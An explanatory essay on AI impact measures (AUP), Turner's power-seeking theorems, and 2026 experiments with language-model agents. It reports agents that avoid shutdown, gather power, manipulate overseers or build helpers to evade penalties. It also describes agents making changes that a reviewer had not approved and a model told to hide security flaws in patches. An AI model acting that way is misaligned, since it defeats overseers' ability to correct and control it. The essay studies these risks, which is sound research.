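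The autoencoder may account for part of the success. It learns a number that helps it reconstruct what the agent sees, so its output isn't a random goal like those used in 2019. When the researchers used a random weighting of the agent's view instead, side effects fell by 48% in the task with randomly appearing cells but only slightly in the others.

The experiments show that AUP can reduce damage in a world too large for the exact form of relative reachability. They don't add to the evidence from Correction, because the four tasks had no off-switch and nobody to correct the agent. Turner and his co-authors also warned that an agent may have distant effects that don't show up in its auxiliary Q-values. For example, a software agent can do damage on a server it will never use again.

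### Language-model agents in 2026

Language-model agents usually don't come with a Q-function. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) therefore replaces the Q-values in AUP's penalty with scores from a panel of weaker models. Each model scores the agent's proposed action and a cautious alternative, and the penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between the two scores across the panel. The system picks the action with the highest value of U − λ × Penalty, where U is the agent's own rating of the action.

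They also replaced the fixed λ with one that changes after every decision:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the chosen action was harmful and 0 otherwise, α is the rate of harm the designers will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 harmless actions to cancel one harmful action, so λ keeps rising as long as more than one action in 20 does harm. A method called conformal decision theory guarantees that the long-run rate of harm won't exceed α, even if an adversary chooses the situations. The guarantee assumes that a large enough λ always makes the system choose the cautious alternative, and that this alternative is harmless.

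Overman and Bayati tested the system on 300 real software problems from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each problem, each with a different amount of effort. Half the time, on average, it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten reviewers, each a separate call to the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, saw the patch and four random files from the project. The patch written with the least effort served as the cautious alternative.

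| Setting | Chosen patches with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always the least-effort patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| α = 0.05 | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| α = 0.10 | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| α = 0.25 | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of planted flaws stayed close to the target or below it, but keeping it there meant giving up much of the possible gain in problems solved. At α = 0.05, the system solved only 2.3 percentage points more of the problems than it would have by always choosing the least-effort patch, out of a possible gain of 17 points. The absolute value may be part of the reason, because it also penalizes a patch that the reviewers consider safer than the cautious alternative. In the original AUP, the penalty on gains made an agent less likely to avoid shutdown, but a good review isn't a gain in the agent's abilities.

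The loss of reward was smaller in one of two text adventure games with ethical choices. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, setting α to 0.15 reduced the violation rate from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward. In *Pendragon Rising*, setting α to 0.10 reduced the rate from 30% to 8.2%, and the agent kept 76% of its reward.

They also compared the adjustable λ with AUP's fixed one in a gridworld where an agent has to avoid harming animals that are common in summer and rare in winter. Both versions had a harmful step rate of about 22.5%, but the adjustable version earned a reward of 70 and the fixed version 62. The agent with the fixed λ waited too long in winter, when there were few animals to harm.

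Adjusting λ this way requires somebody to recognize harm after it happens, whereas AUP was meant to prevent harm that nobody had thought of. Because λ rises only after something has gone wrong, people must also be able to recover from the failure, which they could not do if an AI system permanently took control. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

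Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, used a penalty even further from AUP. They gave two language-model agents separate programming tasks in a shared project, where a reviewer was supposed to approve changes that one agent needed in the other's files. When the reviewer stopped responding, the agents often made the changes for each other anyway. Some of these changes broke other teams' software, although a safe way to help was always available.

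The researchers then told the agents that they would lose 10 points for every failed test belonging to an absent team. This resembles deducting points for a broken vase, since somebody had to write a test for each kind of damage. Over 20 runs of ten tasks with GPT-6 Luna, the share of tasks in which the agents did a favor fell from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the share of those favors that did harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. The share of all tasks with a harmful favor therefore fell from about 34% to 17%, while the share with a harmless one rose from about 43% to 54%. The agents helped a little less often, but they mostly switched to safer ways of helping.

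Taking points away may not have been necessary to reduce harm. When Choudhury and colleagues instead gave the agents a report of what their earlier changes had broken, the share of favors that did harm fell to 25.5%, or to 20.7% if the report identified the exact lines responsible. The agents also did favors more often than before, in 82.5% and 87% of tasks respectively.

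## How the purpose of impact measures shifted from side effects to power

AUP kept agents from wedging crates into corners or disabling off-switches, even though Turner and his co-authors had drawn its auxiliary goals at random. In an interview on AXRP, Turner said that in 2019 he had "no idea" on a formal level why this worked. He did have intuitions, such as that a dead agent can't achieve any goal and a faster one can achieve most goals better. To find out what such different goals have in common, he worked through small MDPs and asked what AUP would do in each. He realized that the explanation would also bear on instrumental convergence, which led to his paper on power.

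### How one project led to the other

Turner said this in retrospect, but his earlier writing supports most of it and shows that he was thinking about power before the puzzle arose. He introduced AUP in 2018 on the forum LessWrong, where he posts as TurnTrout. He presented it as a way to reduce impact that also seemed to go far toward neutralizing three of Omohundro's drives: self-improvement, self-protection and the acquisition of resources. In forum comments from before the power paper, he wrote that he expected random goals to work for the same reasons that people worried about instrumental convergence. So the instrumental convergence thesis helped to inspire AUP, and a puzzle about AUP then led to theorems about instrumental convergence.

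The 2018 post also contains an early attempt at a proof. Suppose an action changes how well the agent can do at its own goal, compared with doing nothing. Turner argued that the action must then change how well the agent could do at some other goal, because another goal will also favor the observations that the agent now expects. A commenter found the proof unclear and offered a simpler one that constructs the other goal by hand. Neither proof explains why random goals work, because each shows only that the action affects some other goal, and a designer who draws five goals from an enormous number is unlikely to draw that one. An explanation would have to show that the action affects most goals.

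The connection is harder to see in the power paper. Turner (2019) wrote an early version alone, *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, and began it with the warnings of Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell, and skeptics who thought such warnings treated machines too much like people. He cited AUP in his review of related work, for the speculation that a state's optimal value is heavily correlated across reward functions. The order is clearer in his dissertation, which has three chapters on side effects followed by two on power. In its abstract, Turner asks whether people could build smart agents that have limited impact and don't seek power on their own, even without knowing how to align an AI's behavior with human interests.

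### Impact as a change in what someone can do

While working on the theorems, Turner wrote *Reframing Impact*, a sequence of illustrated forum posts about why some events feel like a big deal. He argued that an event matters to someone because it changes how well they can get what they want.

TurnTrout (2019) argued in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* that physical change is a poor guide to impact. Jumbling up stars that nobody could ever reach would move a vast amount of matter without affecting anyone's prospects. Losing your keys moves very little matter but can ruin your day. TurnTrout also asked readers to imagine receiving a $20,000 bonus while having no idea what anything is made of. He predicted that the bonus would feel just as important, so the feeling can't depend on a detailed description of the physical world.

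Some events matter only to agents with particular goals. Turner invented the Pebblehoarders, who are devastated when their pebbles turn into blocks of obsidian, though few humans would mind. An asteroid strike reduces nearly everyone's attainable utility, whatever their goals. Many events fall in between. For instance, when a flood covers a forest, it becomes harder for deer to survive there and easier for fish.

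On this account, a vase matters only because of what somebody could have done with it. Turner avoided using vases as examples in the early posts because he thought their popularity was "a symptom of an incorrect frame", although his first post on impact was called *Worrying about the Vase*. One reader replied that if AUP wasn't about effects on the world, it shouldn't be called an impact measure.

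On this account, the owner of a broken vase has lost an ability, but AUP measures the robot's abilities. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised this difference with Turner, who answered that a robot's abilities are much easier to define than a person's. He also thought the two were linked as long as people can correct the robot. If the robot can still do what its owner wants, the owner can tell it to.

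The link no longer holds if the robot stops taking instructions. In one of Turner's examples, somebody takes over your settlement, fortifies it and hires guards to keep you out. They could now give you whatever you wanted from the land, but they might not. The robot that locked the vases in a cupboard and kept the key was in a similar position. A penalty on the robot's gains can make up for this only if whatever people lose shows up as a gain for the robot.

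### Power as a common means

Turner hypothesized that most random goals depend on the same means. He described power as a common currency for achieving goals and later defined it as the ability to achieve goals in general.

Suppose a robot's ability to achieve any goal is proportional to its money. Each dollar adds 0.5 to its attainable utility for painting houses, 0.2 for growing tomatoes and 0.001 for photographing puddles. If the robot goes from $100 to $200, the three attainable utilities rise by 50, 20 and 0.1. AUP divides each change by the utility the robot could have attained after doing nothing, which is also 50, 20 and 0.1 respectively. The scaled penalty is 1 whichever goal the designers draw, so they can use one random goal instead of a thousand and get the same penalty.

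Breaking a vase mostly affects goals that involve the vase, and a few randomly chosen goals might not include one that does. So if the hypothesis is right, random goals should detect gains in power better than they detect particular kinds of damage. The success of a single auxiliary goal in SafeLife fits the hypothesis only loosely, because that goal wasn't really random.

Krakovna raised a different problem in a forum discussion. She argued that most random goals in the real world would reward particular arrangements of air molecules, so the penalty would depend mainly on things nobody cares about. Turner replied that his version for the real world defined goals by what the agent does and observes instead of by the physical state. He later recommended giving auxiliary goals the same format as the reward for the actual task. That should help, but it also makes the penalty depend on what the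 designers think is worth describing.

### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

Turner also thought power-seeking was a big part of why a slightly wrong objective might lead to disaster. According to Goodhart's law, optimizing a stand-in for what you want will give you less of what you actually want. On AXRP, Turner said the law didn't explain why the result would be so bad that everyone dies, instead of just a little bad.

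An incomplete objective can explain some damage, but Turner wanted a further reason to expect an enormous amount. TurnTrout (2020), in *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, offered one:

"Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives."

Turner used "catastrophe" to mean an event that destroys people's ability to get what they want. He called a goal aligned if every optimal policy for it does what people want, at least when the agent cares enough about the future. The conjecture is about optimal agents in the real world or another complex world with other agents, so tic-tac-toe programs aren't counterexamples.

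Turner argued that agents want control because events rarely turn out best for their goals without intervention. This leads to conflict, since several agents can't all control the same resources. To show that similar goals don't prevent conflict, he imagined two agents, Ogre and Giant, that have identical reward functions and are each rewarded for their own power. Each could gain by overthrowing the other, just as two agents that both want to drink coffee compete for the same coffee.

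The argument also depends on people being reasonably safe as long as they keep control of the future. Turner granted that human values are fragile in the sense that a machine optimizing a copy of them with boredom left out might repeat a single pleasant experience forever. But he didn't think people's ability to create value was fragile in the same way. An agent that valued only universes where nobody had ever tied a shoe could never recover once someone tied one, whereas people can usually recover from a bad event by making things better elsewhere, provided they still have time, energy and resources.

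Turner considered a possible counterexample, a trauma that left all humans unable to get what they wanted but affected no other kind of agent. He replied that such a trauma would also stop people from doing simple things like building red cubes, so it would be a loss of power too. The reply works, but it makes the claim that people who keep control avoid catastrophe nearly true by definition, because anything that ruins people's prospects counts as taking away their control. The argument then depends mostly on what would lead an agent to take control away.

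Turner argued that, realistically, agents would cause catastrophes only to gain power for their own goals. He made an exception for "evil" goals, which value harm for its own sake. But Russell's ocean machine has no such goal, and it suffocates everyone without needing more power. Turner accepted that cases like this can happen. For example, an AI could trigger a nuclear war by mismanaging a power grid. He claimed only that when a catastrophic policy is optimal, the reason is usually power-seeking.

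In a later discussion, a reader gave the example of a health assistant whose reward is highest when its patient is dead, because dead people can't get sick. Killing the patient wouldn't give the assistant any power. Turner agreed that this would be bad but said it wasn't a catastrophe in his sense, because it didn't threaten humanity's existence. His reply would be much weaker if one assistant looked after everybody.

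The conjecture is that catastrophic harm will usually come from an agent acquiring the means to its goal, and seldom from a mere by-product like the broken vase. If Turner is right, the vase example leaves out what makes misspecified objectives so dangerous. Otherwise, the example is more relevant to the argument about catastrophe than it seems, because a capable enough machine could cause one through careless optimization alone.

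Turner also wanted to conclude that an agent with no incentive to gain power won't cause a catastrophe, but this doesn't follow from the conjecture as worded. One commenter gave the analogy of people teleported to the moon, who tend to die because there is no oxygen. Giving them oxygen wouldn't necessarily save them, since they could die in other ways. Turner replied that he meant the stronger claim that if the optimal policy for a goal that isn't evil is catastrophic, power-seeking is the reason. His conclusion does follow from this version, but cases like the ocean machine contradict it. At the end of the sequence, he put the probability that the conjecture is true at 70%.

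### Penalizing an agent for getting better at its own goal

For most of the sequence, Turner discussed a conceptual version of AUP instead of a particular formula. In this version, the agent earns its usual reward minus a penalty for changing its power, in the ordinary sense of "power". A paperclip-making agent under this rule wouldn't build many factories or copy itself, but it might read a book on making paperclips and become slightly more efficient. Turner was 85% confident that the conceptual version would prevent catastrophe if the conjecture was true. He was 70% confident in the conjecture, so his estimates imply about a 60% chance that both hold.

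To get closer to a formula, Turner had to choose a measure of power, and he proposed the agent's ability to achieve its own goal. An alternative was to measure how well the agent could do at a goal that only rewards it for staying switched on, but a very capable agent might become much better at its real task without becoming measurably better at staying on. In a later review of his 2018 post, Turner described the result as an agent that maximizes a utility function while penalizing itself for becoming more able to maximize it.

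In the version he reached in 2020, the agent optimizes

R(s, a) − λ × max(V after a − V after no-op, 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, no-op))

Here V is the optimal value for the agent's real task, and the two values in the numerator are what the agent expects one step later. The numerator leaves out the agent's immediate reward, so the agent can make paperclips without a penalty. It counts only gains, because Turner didn't want to discourage the agent from passing up opportunities. The denominator is what the agent would lose by waiting a step. Turner added it because he thought a very capable agent might take power from people while its optimal value rose only slightly, say from 0.9 to 0.99.

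Turner reported one test, in the off-switch gridworld. The agent disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or lower, whereas model-free AUP had done so at any λ up to 1. One commenter thought this was far too little evidence. Another wanted to see that such an agent could put a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world, and worried that as λ increased, the agent might go straight from taking over the world to doing nothing.

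### Sparing vases and preventing takeovers

In a forum discussion after the power paper appeared, Turner distinguished two purposes of impact measures: stopping catastrophic power-seeking by very capable AI systems, and discouraging particular side effects, such as breaking vases or running over ten cats instead of two pigeons. He concentrated on power because he thought that, at least for superhuman agents, preventing side effects was hopeless without preventing power-seeking.

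He illustrated the difference with a vase on the other side of the planet. Suppose a robot in Berkeley, 5,000 steps from Perth, sends a command that makes a forklift there crush a vase. With γ = 0.996, the value the 2019 experiments used, a goal that gives a reward of 1 for reaching the intact vase is worth only 0.996⁵⁰⁰⁰ to the robot, or about two billionths. Losing the ability to achieve that goal therefore barely changes the penalty, even though the vase's owner loses as much as if the robot had been in the room.

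Penalizing the agent for getting better at its own goal can fail even when the vase is nearby. In the box task, the careless reward function gives a reward of 1 for any delivery. The robot's optimal value is 1 before the delivery and 0 afterwards, because there is no more reward to collect. Going straight reduces the robot's ability to earn future reward, so it isn't penalized. Going around isn't penalized either, since the robot can still earn 1 from Halfway. The robot therefore goes straight and breaks the vase no matter how large λ is.

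A designer who wants a careful household robot may therefore need a different penalty from one who wants to prevent an AI takeover. On AXRP, Turner described avoiding side effects as a practical aim for the present or near future. He expected the biggest losses from a single AI powerful enough to shape the world to come from it taking power, rather than from side effects such as broken vases.

Another participant in the forum discussion accepted that optimal agents tend to seek power but thought this becomes catastrophic mainly when two or more power-seeking agents with different goals share a world. The participant therefore wanted models with at least two such agents. Turner replied that a minimal design shouldn't have to account for anyone else's power, as long as the AI itself didn't gain much. But how much is too much depends on how much power people have, since a gain that is harmless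 in a well-defended building might be enough to take over a poorly defended one.

### Ways around the penalty

The objection that Turner found hardest to answer involves a second agent. A commenter named Ofer raised it, and Stuart Armstrong developed it. The first agent builds a helper that pursues the same goal and limits what its builder can do. The builder's measured abilities then hardly change, although the helper may have a great deal of power. Turner replied that building the helper makes the agent better able to get its goal achieved, so the conceptual version of AUP would penalize building it. Armstrong showed that the actual formula might not, because the agent could make working on the helper and pausing for a step have the same value.

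Armstrong thought the underlying problem was that an agent can restrict its own future actions and so change what the formula measures. Turner largely agreed. He said the objection had survived several revisions, which was some evidence that it was harder to answer than the others, but not strong evidence that AUP was doomed.

Even without a helper, an agent can gain power in small steps. Suppose it could take control of a building in ten steps, control would be worth 1,000 to it, and γ = 0.999. Each step puts it only one step ahead of where waiting would have left it, so its optimal value is only about 1 higher than if it had waited. Over the whole plan, the measured gains add up to about 10.

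The denominator in Turner's 2020 formula largely fixes this. The agent also loses about 1 by waiting a step, so the penalty is about λ per step and about 10λ for the whole plan. But the total would still be about 10λ if control were worth a million. If the agent has no other source of reward, λ has to be about 100 to deter it from the smaller prize and about 100,000 to deter it from the larger one. Turner proposed starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent became useful. This is safe if catastrophic plans always incur a much larger penalty than reasonable ones, and he suggested a factor of ten. In this example the penalty depends on the number of steps, not the size of the gain, so a short takeover might not meet that condition.

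Inaction rollouts, which compare the agent's abilities after a longer wait, don't help if the agent could take over the building just as easily next week. In 2018 Turner considered a default in which the agent asks its engineers to inspect its plan and then does nothing for a month or two. If the engineers would dislike the plan and shut the agent down, it would have almost no power under that default, so carrying out the plan would count as a huge gain in power. For this to work, the agent would have to predict the engineers' response, and the engineers would have to recognize a dangerous plan.

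Turner also cautioned that even a successful AUP agent might let people switch it off and still manipulate them into not wanting to. He thought AUP would discourage manipulation only when it was a way to gain power.

### Doing nothing as a standard

All of these penalties compare the agent's action with a default, usually doing nothing. On AXRP, Turner described a world shaped like a branching tree, in which the agent always has to move forward and every move closes off some options. Such a world has no neutral action. He suggested that a good default keeps the agent able to pursue whatever goal people might give it later, but he didn't think this was the full explanation.

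Turner's one idea for generating a default where none exists was to use the policy that gains the most power. In a small gridworld, such a policy would go around the crate instead of pushing it into a corner. Filan pointed out that in the real world it would gather resources, which is far from inaction. Turner agreed that it would be the wrong default there and thought a policy of maintaining power would probably be better, but both policies would take the sushi off the conveyor belt to keep options open.

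Lindner and colleagues added that doing nothing can crash a car under any inaction baseline, because an agent that takes over from a human driver starts with the car already moving. They considered designing a safe default for continuous control an unsolved problem.

Researchers also tried to work out when an agent should undo its own actions. An agent that opens the front door to go to the shop should close it afterward, because opening it was only a step toward the shop. But an agent whose task is to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt shouldn't put it back, because the purpose of the task was to keep the vase intact. Neither inaction baseline makes this distinction. Turner pointed out that when the stepwise baseline uses long simulations of inaction, it can penalize the agent both for opening the door and for closing it.

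Filan suggested telling the agent which changes are steps toward the task and which are the task's purpose, or which changes are caused by people and which by something like the wind. Turner thought either distinction might be good enough in practice but expected a capable agent to find cases where the distinction failed. Besides the incentive to resist shutdown, Lindner and colleagues found two other problems with Krakovna's remedy of rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done. For some tasks, it is unclear when they are complete, and a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also make it ignore the harm the finished work does.

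They also objected that in some worlds, small actions have large effects. If taking one step to the left changes next month's weather, almost everything the agent does moves the world far from the baseline. With a high λ the agent does nothing, and with a low one it may be free to cause real harm. They thought this problem matters most for typical actions, such as moving around, because the agent needs them for nearly every task. The agent loses less if the penalty stops it from firing its weapons.

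Better prediction makes the problem worse because a more capable agent foresees more consequences. A coarser description of the world may not help either, since it would still include the weather. Lindner and colleagues concluded that the penalty must distinguish a hurricane from an ordinary change in the weather, which requires some information about what people value.

Turner replied that an AUP agent has to track only its effects on its own abilities, not all its effects on the world. Rain next month may leave those abilities almost unchanged. This is a good reply when the concern is power, but it doesn't help a designer who also wants to protect people from a hurricane that leaves the agent unharmed.

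### The cost of caution

A penalty on power also makes an agent less useful. In the comments on Turner's 2018 post, Krakovna pointed out that a shutdown button might be a supervisor's signal, which the agent should respect, or an obstacle, which it should remove. Penalizing gains in power discourages the agent from removing it in either case. Turner accepted that AUP would restrict well-intentioned agents along with dangerous ones. For example, he thought a low-impact agent couldn't be asked to protect the world from other AI systems, because that would take a lot of power.

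Developers may not accept this drawback. On AXRP, Turner imagined that each developer had a knob controlling how much impact its AI could have. Competition would push them to turn it up a little further, and since each would decide separately, the least cautious could determine the outcome. If 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of turning the knob too far, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. Even a penalty that worked perfectly at the right setting wouldn't prevent this.

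Turner thought impact measures would be most valuable in a world where people could build powerful AI but couldn't align it. But in that world, one developer who removed the penalty could cause the catastrophe that everyone else had avoided. He was also unsure whether limiting each AI separately would help if people lost control gradually, through the combined effect of many systems.

By the end of *Reframing Impact*, Alex Turner wasn't very excited about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI. He valued the research mainly because it had made him and others less confused about power and instrumental convergence. In May 2023 he became more critical of that work too. In a note at the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his informal guide to the theorems, he called the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment".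 He objected that it treats reward functions as specifying an agent's goals. He argued that rewards shape a system's behavior during training but don't necessarily become its goals. The same objection applies to the catastrophic convergence conjecture, which also treats a reward function as the agent's goal.

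## The power-seeking theorems and their formal link to the impact penalty

Turner had wanted to know why unrelated goals so often depend on the same things. In 2021, Turner and colleagues partly answered this with theorems about optimal policies. Roughly, if one action leaves an agent with every kind of option that a second action would, at least as many reward functions favor the first as favor the second. Shutdown leaves an agent with almost no options, so most reward functions favor avoiding it.

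### Averaging over goals

Following a prominent view in philosophy, they treated power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. A state's optimal value measures how well the agent could do at one goal from there, so they averaged it over many goals. In this work the agent earns a reward R(s) for being in state s, whatever it does there. The measure is

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of V(s) − R(s)

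where the average runs over some distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer do anything about. The fraction turns a discounted total into an average per step. With γ = 0.9, all the steps after the present one have a combined weight of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, and the fraction comes to 1/9.

Their main example has eight states. From Start, the agent can go left, go right or shut down for good. Going left leads through a passage to two states, upper left and lower left. The agent can stay in lower left indefinitely, but from upper left it has to go back to lower left after one step. Going right leads through a similar passage to upper right and lower right, where the agent can stay in either state or move between them.

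Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down collects the same reward forever, which averages 1/2. From lower right, the agent can settle in the better of two states, whose reward averages 2/3. From lower left, it can visit the better of two states every other step, but it has to spend the remaining steps in lower left, where the reward averages 1/2.

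| State | Average V at γ = 0.9 | POWER | POWER at γ = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shutdown | 5 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Lower left | 5.79 | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) | 0.588 |
| Lower right | 6.5 | 2/3 | 0.667 |

How states rank by POWER depends on the distribution over reward functions. If every reward function in the distribution rewards being shut down, the shutdown state has the most POWER.

POWER also assumes that the agent can find the best policy for any goal. Some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, but Turner and his co-authors thought it wrong to conclude that you have the power to win the lottery. They therefore defined a second version that uses only the policies an agent knows how to find. An agent can gain this kind of power just by learning. In one of their examples, with uniform random rewards, an agent that acts at random has a power of 1/2. This rises to 3/4 once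 the agent can reach three of five final states, and to 5/6 once it can reach all five.

### Shuffling the rewards

To get results that don't depend on one distribution, they compared each reward function with its shuffled versions. The *orbit* of a reward function is the set of all functions you can make by rearranging its rewards among the states. With eight states, a function that gives 1 to one state and 0 to the rest has an orbit of eight functions. If it gives 1 to two states and 0 to the rest, its orbit has 28.

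In these theorems, one state has more POWER than another "for most reward functions" if, in every orbit, it has strictly more POWER for at least as many members as the other does. The same rule defines when one action is optimal more often than another for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues compared this to a vote that one side can't lose but might only tie.

The proof pairs up the voters. Take any reward function R that makes lower left more valuable than lower right. Make a new function, R*, by swapping the rewards of the two lower states and swapping the rewards of the two upper states. Then

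V(lower right, R*) ≥ V(lower left, R) > V(lower right, R) ≥ V(lower left, R*)

The first inequality holds because an agent in lower right can copy anything an agent in lower left could do, and under R* it collects the same rewards in the same order. The second is the assumption about R. The last holds because an agent in lower right under R can match anything an agent in lower left does under R*. So R* favors lower right. Swapping again gives back R, so no two functions share a partner, and each function that favors lower left is paired with a different one that favors lower right.

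Some reward functions also favor lower right without having a counterpart that favors the left. Suppose both upper states give a reward of 1 and every other state gives 0. The swap leaves this function unchanged, and the agent does better on the right because it can stay in the upper state there.

The margin can be small. There are 28 ways to give two states a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, going right from Start is best in ten of them and going left is best in eight. In the other ten, left and right tie or shutdown is better than both. If only one state is rewarded, left and right are each best for three reward functions.

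The relabeling has to consist of swaps, and Turner's dissertation gives an example of what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose plan A spends 5 steps in the second of three states and 10 in the third, while plan B spends 10 in the first and 5 in the third. Moving every label along by one place turns A into B, but A still has an advantage when just one state pays a reward, because A does better if that state is the second or the third, and B does better only if it is the first.

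### Why optimal agents avoid shutdown

Turner and colleagues used this pairing argument to prove several results. In Proposition 6.6, they showed that if one state's possible futures include a relabeled copy of all the futures worth choosing from another state, the first state has at least as much POWER for most distributions. In Proposition 6.9, they showed that under some further conditions on how the agent can reach the states involved, the action that keeps more options open leads to more POWER and is optimal at least as often.

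Both propositions hold at every discount factor, but the relabeled futures must match at every time step, and few realistic environments are that symmetrical. Theorem 6.13 requires less symmetry because it applies only to agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future. For these agents, only the long-run outcome matters, because a finite number of steps on the way there doesn't affect the average. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a relabeled copy of another, and neither overlaps with the remaining outcomes, most reward functions favor ending up in the larger set.

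Corollary 6.14 applies this to any single state in which an agent could stay forever. If there is at least one other such state, most reward functions make it optimal to end up somewhere else. A robot can pass through the middle of a room on its way to another state, but an agent can't leave shutdown, so it can only end up elsewhere by avoiding shutdown altogether. In the eight-state example with random rewards, ending in shutdown is optimal for only about 24% of reward functions.

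Turner and his co-authors also applied the corollary to Pac-Man, keeping the rules of movement but letting the reward function vary. If going left means immediate death by a ghost, it leads only to the game-over screen, while staying alive gives access to thousands of other long-run outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favor staying alive, even though few resemble the game's actual score.

The theorem covers agents that maximize average reward, but a real designer would usually choose a discount factor a little below 1. Turner later proved that, for almost all reward functions, an optimal agent ends up in the same place under average reward as it does with a discount factor close enough to 1. The exceptions can include functions that give a reward of 1 in a single state and 0 elsewhere, which designers often write even though they are a vanishingly small share of all reward functions.

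An optimal action can also reduce an agent's POWER. A forum commenter described something like a car on a one-way street with five places to stop, the last of which amounts to being switched off. With random rewards and unlimited patience, the first place has a POWER of 5/6, because the agent can still choose the best of five. Driving on reduces this to 4/5. Yet driving on is optimal for four reward functions in five, because the best place to stop is probably further along. Turner replied that the theorem is about where agents end up, and the car goes all the way to the last place for only one reward function in five.

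The same commenter pointed out that randomness can break the symmetry. If the ghosts in Pac-Man move at random and their positions are part of the state, no policy can reach a particular final screen with certainty. The outcomes of staying alive then don't include an exact copy of the outcome of dying. Turner and his co-authors acknowledged this difficulty in the paper and hoped that later work would handle almost symmetrical environments. The theorem as stated doesn't cover them, though it would be strange if a little noise removed agents' tendency to stay alive.

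### Keeping options and gathering resources

None of these theorems shows that agents gather resources. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that very patient optimal agents tend to do so at the expense of any other agents around, and said they didn't yet understand formally when seeking POWER takes power away from others.

Turner's dissertation shows that with γ = 1, an agent can never expect an action to increase its POWER. Like undiscounted reachability, POWER then already includes whatever the agent could obtain later, so seeking power just means not losing options. But the third premise of the argument for catastrophe is about gaining resources and control.

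Benson-Tilsen and Soares had modeled resources directly, without using an impact measure. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares was executive director, announced their paper in *New paper* (November 2015), before the vase example existed. In their model, resources determine which actions an agent can take in each region of the universe. They call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it produces resources and returns whatever it borrows along the way. Building solar panels is an example, because it uses energy at first and the panels later produce more.

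Suppose the agent is indifferent to some region, and the resources from a cheap lunch there would let it do better elsewhere than it could without them. Then every optimal strategy takes resources from that region. A further theorem covers an agent that cares about the region a little. Suppose the resources would raise its score elsewhere from 100 to 110, while the state of the region itself can change its score by at most 5. Every optimal strategy still takes resources from the region, because the gain of 10 is larger than any possible loss of up to 5.

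They illustrated this with a toy universe made of regions full of bits. The agent can gain one unit of energy by burning a 0 or a 1, which destroys the bit, or spend one unit to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If those regions initially contain enough 0s, the agent burns all the bits, or all but one, in a region it is indifferent to. If it does care about the region, it flips or burns nearly every 0 there. People who lived in the region and liked a particular pattern of bits would lose it either way.

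They used the model to answer the suggestion that powerful machines would leave people alone because space has far more energy to offer. Even if an agent has a richer source elsewhere, it has no reason to skip a second source that yields more energy than it takes to harvest. By their figures, an average square meter of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds another 100 million in plants and other living matter.

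These results come closer to the third premise than those of 2021 do, but they also assume more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assumed that some resources are useful and easy to acquire, and showed that an optimal agent takes them. Turner and colleagues assumed nothing about usefulness and counted reward functions instead, so their results cover only options. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) includes a proof that limits any approach of this kind. No form of power that most goals favor can rank every pair of options an agent might face, so the convergence thesis yields no prediction for many choices. Thorstad separately argues that a catastrophe depends on how much power agents pursue, as well as on whether they pursue any.

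### An inequality between POWER and the AUP penalty

In 2019 Turner and colleagues generated AUP's auxiliary goals by drawing an independent random reward for each state. The first POWER calculation above averages over goals of the same kind, so we would expect the penalty and POWER to be related. Their definitions imply an inequality between them.

Let s₁ be the state the agent reaches by taking action a, and s₀ the state it reaches by doing nothing. The rewards of all states are independent and have the same distribution, so R(s₁) and R(s₀) have the same average and cancel out. That leaves

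POWER(s₁) − POWER(s₀) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of V(s₁) − V(s₀)

Each auxiliary Q-value is the reward of the present state plus γ times the optimal value of the next one. The difference between the two V's is therefore the difference between the two Q-values, divided by γ. Finally, the average of some positive and negative numbers is never larger in size than the average of their absolute values, because gains and losses can cancel only in the first. So

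|change in POWER| ≤ (1 − γ)/γ² × the average of |Q(s, a) − Q(s, no-op)|

The unscaled AUP penalty, divided by the number of auxiliary goals, estimates the average on the right. In his dissertation, Turner proves a very similar inequality for average optimal value instead of POWER.

Suppose an agent will be shut down if it does nothing, and some action takes it to the lower-right state instead. The difference in POWER is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. With γ = 0.9, the factor (1 − γ)/γ² is about 0.123, so the average penalty must be at least 1.35. The actual average is higher, about 2.93, because shutdown is better for some random goals and AUP adds those losses to the gains. The gains contribute about 2.14 and the losses about 0.79, so a penalty on losses alone would be just over a quarter as large. This fits the gridworld result that agents penalized only for losses still disabled their off-switch.

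The inequality doesn't work in reverse. Suppose the agent ends up locked in one room if it does nothing and in another if it acts, and each room is a single state. Its POWER is 1/2 in both. But the two rooms' rewards differ by 1/3 on average, and the agent collects that difference forever, so the average penalty is 0.9 × 10 × 1/3 = 3. AUP would penalize acting here slightly more than it penalized escaping shutdown, even though the agent gains no power.

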